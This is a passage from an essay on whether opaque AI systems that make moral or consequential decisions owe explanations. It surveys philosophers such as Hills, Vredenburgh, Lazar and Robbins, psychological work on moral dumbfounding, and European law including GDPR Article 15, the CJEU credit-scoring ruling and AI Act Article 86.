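3. A bare verdict gives her, at most, the knowledge that it is right.
4. So if she is able to think about a moral question herself, she shouldn't settle it by accepting a bare verdict.

Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what would follow if the details were different. The father has no such ability if he has only the model's verdict, so if he finds out that another child needs the same medicine, he has to consult the model again.

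Hills's later survey, *Moral Testimony* (2013), discusses other explanations of why such trust seems wrong. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge to pass on, or relying on other people's verdicts damages one's character. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects the worry with Kant, who thought that morality requires us to act because of our duty. Someone who acts only because she was told to does not meet this requirement.

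The philosopher Sarah McGrath found this discomfort puzzling. Nobody minds when a driver takes a mechanic's word about the brakes. If moral questions have correct answers and some people are better at finding them, taking their word should seem just as sensible. Yet philosophers have called doing so "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy", as *A plea for moral deference* documents. McGrath noted one relevant difference. We can check a mechanic's record by seeing whether the cars stop, but we have no comparable way to check a supposed moral expert. A model's user has the same difficulty because there is no independent standard of right answers for checking its moral verdicts.

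Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that people take moral advice all the time and are often right to. A manager might have to choose between two employees for a promotion, one of them a close friend. If she suspects her judgement is biased, asks a colleague what would be fair, and does what he recommends, she seems conscientious rather than lazy. Sliwa thinks the cases that do seem odd have some other fault. The person may be asking about something any decent adult should know, or may have no good way to tell whom to trust.

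The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives us knowledge without understanding, but argues that this makes it less than ideal rather than bad. If the manager would judge 70 out of 100 such cases correctly and her colleague 95, she would treat employees wrongly in 25 fewer cases by following him. The better understanding she would have from judging for herself would do little to make up for wronging those employees.

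Hills's conclusion is therefore too strong, at least when a reliable adviser is available and the decision affects other people. Her third premise is harder to dispute, but it applies only to verdicts given without reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when the speaker and the listener work together. A chatbot can do something similar by giving its reasons and answering objections.

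For this purpose, the reasons don't have to be the ones that produced the output. If the father reads in a chatbot's answer that the child will die without the medicine and that the pharmacist can replace it, he can judge for himself how much those facts matter, whatever happened inside the network. Hills gives us grounds to want good reasons from a machine, but not transparency. Opacity matters more when the father can't assess the reasons and has to rely on the chatbot being right.

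### Reasons that someone can contest

The pharmacist doesn't need help to form an opinion about the theft, but if a court excused it, he would want to know the court's reasons so that he could argue against them.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes this interest the basis of a right. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, begins with Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without ever telling him the charge. She compares him with teachers in Washington, D.C., where the city introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to find those who performed poorly. Some lost their jobs and could find nobody to explain why. Her argument has this form:

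1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules they live under, to plan their lives around those rules, and to challenge mistakes.
2. Powerful institutions that people can't avoid are legitimate and fair only if people can do these things.
3. People generally can't do them without an explanation of the rules and decisions.
4. Decision-makers can provide such explanations at a tolerable cost.
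5. So people have a right to them.

She has two kinds of explanation in mind. A causal explanation describes what people generally have to do to become likely to repay, so that a loan applicant can plan. A normative explanation gives the rule the bank applied and the reasons for thinking it appropriate, so that the applicant can dispute it.

One might doubt the third premise, because evidence of unfairness could be enough without an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint of discrimination. But most applicants who learned that they had scored "red" would not know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it was relevant to the job.

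The fourth premise is more doubtful for neural networks. Vredenburgh's example of a useful explanation is an Australian programme that looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 26 weeks and nothing after that. The programme would assign her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she was out of work and entitled to help. Anyone who hears the rule can see what is wrong with it. But people wrote that rule, and a trained network contains no such rule that could be published.

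For networks, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules and checking that its outputs match the network's. Suppose a website does this for 10,000 posts that its network has removed, and the simple rules agree with the network on 95% of them. The people who wrote the other 500 posts receive a rule under which their posts should have stayed up. They will win their appeals if the website treats the published rule as binding and the network's departure from it as a mistake. But if it treats the network as right and the rule as a rough guide, the rule doesn't help them.

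### A duty to the public

Vredenburgh's right belongs to the person who is subject to the decision. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that those in power owe explanations to the whole political community:

1. Apart from exceptional cases, people may exercise power over others only within proper limits and with the authority to do so.
2. These conditions require publicity, which means that reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether those in power meet them.
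3. If officials or companies exercise power through computational systems, nobody can find this out unless they can explain how they reach their decisions.
4. So they must be able to explain those decisions to the community.

To support the second premise, he asks us to imagine a state that does nothing unjust but whose citizens could never find out whether it was staying within its limits. He thinks such a state is illegitimate almost by definition. He allows an exception for choices that are a person's own to make, such as some decisions about relationships. A woman who follows an opaque app's advice about whom to marry doesn't owe the public an explanation.

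Lazar's main example is COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending when they decide whom to detain before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, keeps the method secret. Northpointe's chief executive could influence these decisions across many jurisdictions by telling the engineers to use a different definition of fairness. In the past, a single person would have had to go through the legislature or the courts to do that.

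Lazar's argument applies even without the secrecy, because citizens couldn't tell from a network's published weights whether officials were keeping to the rules. They could learn a good deal from statistics, for instance by comparing how often the tool recommends detention for similar defendants of different races. But Lazar counts it as part of legitimate procedure that a person who faces an adverse decision can see the evidence and reasons for it and mount a defence. A table of error rates doesn't let her do this.

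Not everyone accepts such a duty. *No right to an explanation* argues that people have no right to most kinds of explanation in most cases. It rejects both the version of the right that concerns individual bureaucratic decisions and the version based on public reason. A critic could agree that the teachers in Washington were badly treated but say that the city owed them an accurate assessment and a fair appeal. On that view, an explanation is useful only as a means to those things, and is unnecessary when another means works better.

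### Which decisions call for an explanation

By 2019 Microsoft, Google and many other organisations had published principles that called for explainable or transparent AI. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that the requirement should instead apply to decisions that can cause harm, whoever or whatever makes them. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but doesn't mind if she suddenly starts to dance and can't say why. He thinks a general requirement that AI be explicable is as silly as one that children be explicable.

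He gives several examples of opaque systems that need no explanation. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, can at worst lose a game. A bank's fraud detector may block a card by mistake, but the customer can confirm the payment. A system monitoring emergency calls recognised cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds sooner.

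Robbins says this last system can't cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest the caller is no worse off than without it. This isn't quite right, because operators may come to rely on the software and stop listening for themselves, as he concedes in a footnote. A false alarm could also send an ambulance to the wrong patient. The better defence is that the hospital soon finds out who had a cardiac arrest, so the emergency service can count both kinds of mistake.

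The second part of his argument, the catch of the title, would make explainable machine learning pointless as a solution to the moral problem:

1. An explanation gives a person control over a decision only if she can tell whether the machine relied on acceptable considerations.
2. To tell this, she must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. If she knows that, programmers can write those considerations into an ordinary program.
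4. So where a decision requires an explanation, there is no need for an opaque learner.

His example is a bank that uses a machine to decide on loans. If the explanation for refusing an applicant is that she is short and lives in the wrong neighbourhood, the bank should reject the decision. The bank can accept the decision if the explanation is her debts and savings, but then it could have written a program to assess those in the first place.

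The third premise requires a lot of the programmers. A programmer can know that ten considerations are all relevant without knowing what to decide when some are present and others absent. Ten yes-or-no considerations have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody has an opinion about each of them in advance. She may also be able to recognise a bad reason, such as an applicant's height, without being able to list all the good ones.

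Applying a moral rule also requires recognising the considerations it mentions. A website can adopt the rule "remove posts that threaten someone", but no programmer can list every way to make a threat, including sarcasm and new slang. A network could look for threats, and a written rule could determine what happens to the posts the network flags. This would keep the moral standard readable, although someone whose post is removed may still dispute whether it was a threat. Robbins's advice works best for decisions like loans, where the input already consists of meaningful items. Rudin's readable models also do well on such decisions.

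Particularists have a deeper objection. Jonathan Dancy, whose suggestion led Guarini to train a network on moral cases, holds that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if you discover that he stole it from the library. If Dancy is right, a list of acceptable considerations is not enough. The program would also have to detect when each one changes its force, and he doubts that any finite set of rules could capture this.

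This would undermine Robbins's third premise, and it would also be a problem for Vredenburgh, whose explanations consist of rules. But a particularist can still give reasons. She can say that this book should go back to the library because it was stolen, without claiming that stolen property should always go back to its owner. So even if morality can't be reduced to rules, a person can reasonably ask what counted for or against her in her own case.

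### Human judges who can't explain themselves

People often can't give such reasons either. In an experiment from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience and keep it secret. Most of the students condemned them. When students mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, and many then said that they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgements mostly come from fast intuitions and people look for reasons afterwards.

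In 2015 Edward Royzman and colleagues argued that the students had better reasons than the interviewer acknowledged. Many participants in their studies doubted that the siblings would come to no harm. If you think an affair like this usually ends badly, you have a reason to condemn it, even if an experimenter assures you that this one did no harm. Once the researchers took account of such beliefs, and of people who thought incest wrong in itself, they found hardly anyone without a reason. Cillian McHugh and colleagues have since defended dumbfounding, partly because people who appeal to harm in this case don't apply the same principle consistently elsewhere. Researchers still disagree about how common dumbfounding is, but no one in this debate thinks that people can always report what led them to a moral judgement.

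The philosopher Paul Churchland thought it normal to make moral judgements without being able to explain them fully. In the 1990s he proposed that people learn to recognise cruelty or unfairness much as they learn to recognise faces, through changes in the connections in their brains over many examples. A person can pick out her cousin in a crowd without being able to say what she recognised about his face. On this view, a good moral judge always knows more than she can put into words, so a trained network that can't explain its verdicts has a limitation that good human judges share. The comparison with faces is weaker in one respect, because she can call her cousin's name to check that it's him, and no similar check confirms that an act was cruel.

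John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that, as a matter of policy, explanations of machine decisions should be of the same general kind as the ones we accept from people. A judge explains a sentence by citing the facts she considered important and her aims. We don't ask what her neurons were doing, even though research on human bias suggests that her account may leave out a good deal. They said that demanding a more detailed explanation from an algorithm would be a double standard.

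This seems right about the level of detail. A list of attention heads would help the pharmacist as little as a brain scan of the judge would. But a machine's stated reasons may be worth less than a judge's. Her written reasons are useful even if they don't reveal what moved her, because a higher court can examine whether they support the punishment, and lawyers can hold her to them in the next case. If she writes that she was lenient because the thief had no money, she will have to explain herself when she is harsh with another penniless thief. A language model can give the same reason without it affecting how the model judges the next thief, unless somebody checks and corrects the model.

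In 2022, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the double standard, arguing that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard of transparency than people, including in automated transport. It is easy to see why in the case of transport. If a driver swerves and says she mistook a plastic bag for a child, we know roughly what happened and how likely it is to happen again. An engineer given the same explanation for a self-driving car's swerve wouldn't know what to repair, or whether ten thousand other cars have the same fault.

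The computer scientist Judea Pearl, quoted in the Blog of the APA's *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, says that we can forgive our poor understanding of the human brain because other people's brains work the same way as ours. We can guess what a tired or frightened judge might overlook, but people would not have guessed that a network judging moral questions would object to mashing potatoes violently.

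The strongest reason for treating machines differently may be that there are many judges and only one model. Suppose each judge wrongly detains 5% of defendants, and appeals go to a second judge whose mistakes are independent of the first's. The chance that both get a case wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If a model with the same error rate decides the case, and a copy of it hears the appeal with the same input, the chance stays at 5%. Real judges share prejudices, so the gap would be smaller in practice. But Lazar's worry about Northpointe also applies here, because a quirk in the model affects every court that uses it, rather than one judge's courtroom.

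### Separating stakes from moral content

Most of the decisions in this dispute have both serious consequences and moral content, so it is hard to tell which of the two creates the need for reasons. The table separates them. In the table, "right conduct" includes manners.

| | A mistake usually costs little | A mistake can do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Question of fact | Sorting holiday photographs | Detecting a tumour |
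| Question of right conduct | A tip about etiquette | A parole or content moderation decision |

Opacity by itself creates no duty to explain. When software sorts photos, for example, the owner can see the mistakes and correct them. But the stakes can be high even in photo labelling. In 2015 Google's software labelled a picture of two young Black people as gorillas, which caused an outcry. Robbins remarks that nobody would have been satisfied to hear that the picture's features correlated with those of the training images. People knew the label was wrong without an explanation, but they wanted one because the label was an insult.

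Tumour detection shows that high stakes don't always require reasons. Robbins would allow an opaque network to examine moles, since a positive result leads only to a biopsy, and dermatologists also find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like. He underestimates the danger, because a patient whose melanoma the network misses may not get a biopsy and may die. He also notes that such a network performed badly on dark skin. The network is acceptable, if at all, because a hospital can follow up the patients it cleared, separately for each skin colour, and count the cancers. London wants medicine to rely on this kind of evidence. An explanation can still help when the test measures the wrong thing, as the asthma rule showed.

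The etiquette tip has the opposite combination. A chatbot tells a guest to bring wine to dinner, and no laboratory can establish whether that is correct. The host doesn't drink, which makes for an awkward moment at the door. If the chatbot had added that guests usually bring something the host will enjoy, the guest might have thought of flowers. The reason would have been useful, as Hills would expect, but nobody wronged him by omitting it. So the lack of a checkable answer isn't enough to create a duty to give reasons either. But Lazar points out that small effects on individuals can add up to considerable power when they are concentrated. If one chatbot advises hundreds of millions of people about manners, its maker has some influence over what counts as polite.

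In a parole decision, both factors are present, and it contains two questions that are easy to confuse. One is factual: how likely is this prisoner to commit another serious crime? Statistics can partly answer it, although people who stay in prison have no chance to show that they would have behaved well outside. The other question is how much risk justifies keeping someone locked up. Suppose a parole board considers one serious crime by a released prisoner to be as bad as keeping r people in prison needlessly. If p is the probability of a crime, detention does less expected harm than release when

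p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + r)

A board that sets r at 4 will detain anybody whose risk is above 20%, and a board that sets it at 9 will detain anybody above 10%. If both agree that a prisoner's risk is 15%, the first will release him and the second will detain him. No data about reoffending can show which value of r is right. A network trained on past decisions would absorb some mixture of the values that earlier boards used, and the prisoner could not find that mixture in the weights to argue against it.

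The same is true when a website removes a post for being hateful. The author may dispute the facts, by denying that she wrote what was attributed to her, or she may say that her joke was fair. In the second case, the classifier's high rate of agreement with annotators doesn't answer her, because she needs to know what the objection is before she can reply to it.

One possible response is to train the network to be ethical. The post on the Blog of the APA suggests building moral goals into the loss function, and favours virtue ethics or care ethics because they allow degrees of goodness rather than rigid rules. The author asks how much we need to care why a system works if it reliably improves patients' outcomes. We may not need to care much in medicine, since doctors can count who recovers. But to train a network to be kind, engineers need a number for how kind each action was, and people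 disagree about that number in cases such as parole or hateful jokes.

### What European law requires

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. These are decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

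In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, explained what this means in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The contract would have cost ten euros a month, according to heise online's *ECJ*. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation she receives must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. This is close to Vredenburgh's reason for a right to explanation and has little to do with Hills's.

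The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires a firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complicated formula or a description of every step is not enough, because she couldn't understand it, so a firm that handed over all the weights of a neural network would not comply. The court suggested that a firm might instead tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A firm can give this counterfactual explanation even if its network is opaque. But the words "actually applied" seem to exclude a plausible story unconnected with how the system reached its result, and a firm that doesn't know what its network responds to may struggle to show that its explanation isn't such a story.

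Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Under the text in RGPD's *Article 86*, a person can demand that the organisation using an AI system give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 applies even if a machine didn't decide alone. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants the explanations to be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively.

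Article 86 of the EU's AI Act appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, as scheduled. The EU changed the Act's timetable in July 2026, but not every provision was delayed, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses. The change postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems on a list called Annex III, and the rules for classifying these systems are in the postponed sections. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Until then, a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain, and it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

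Annex III lists uses of AI, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. The Act applies only to AI systems, but a system doesn't get onto the list by being a deep network or having many parameters. The Act treats the two image classifiers in the table much as the argument about checking would suggest. The photo-album classifier isn't on the list. Software that detects tumours generally counts as high-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. It must meet safety requirements, but Article 86 gives the patient no right to an explanation of its output.

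A tool that helps to assess a prisoner's risk of reoffending can fall under Annex III of the EU's AI Act. Content moderation doesn't, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires websites that remove a user's post to give her a specific statement of reasons and say whether they used automated means. The same duty applies when a human moderator removes the post.

The lists don't separate fact from morality, however. Annex III includes credit scoring, although whether someone repays a loan is a question of fact and lenders can test their predictions. Legislators seem to have based the lists on whether an organisation is using a system to decide something important about a person, rather than on whether the output is a moral judgement. A chatbot that advises a father about stealing medicine makes no decision about him, so neither Article 15 nor Article 86 would normally entitle him to know why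 it answered "justified".
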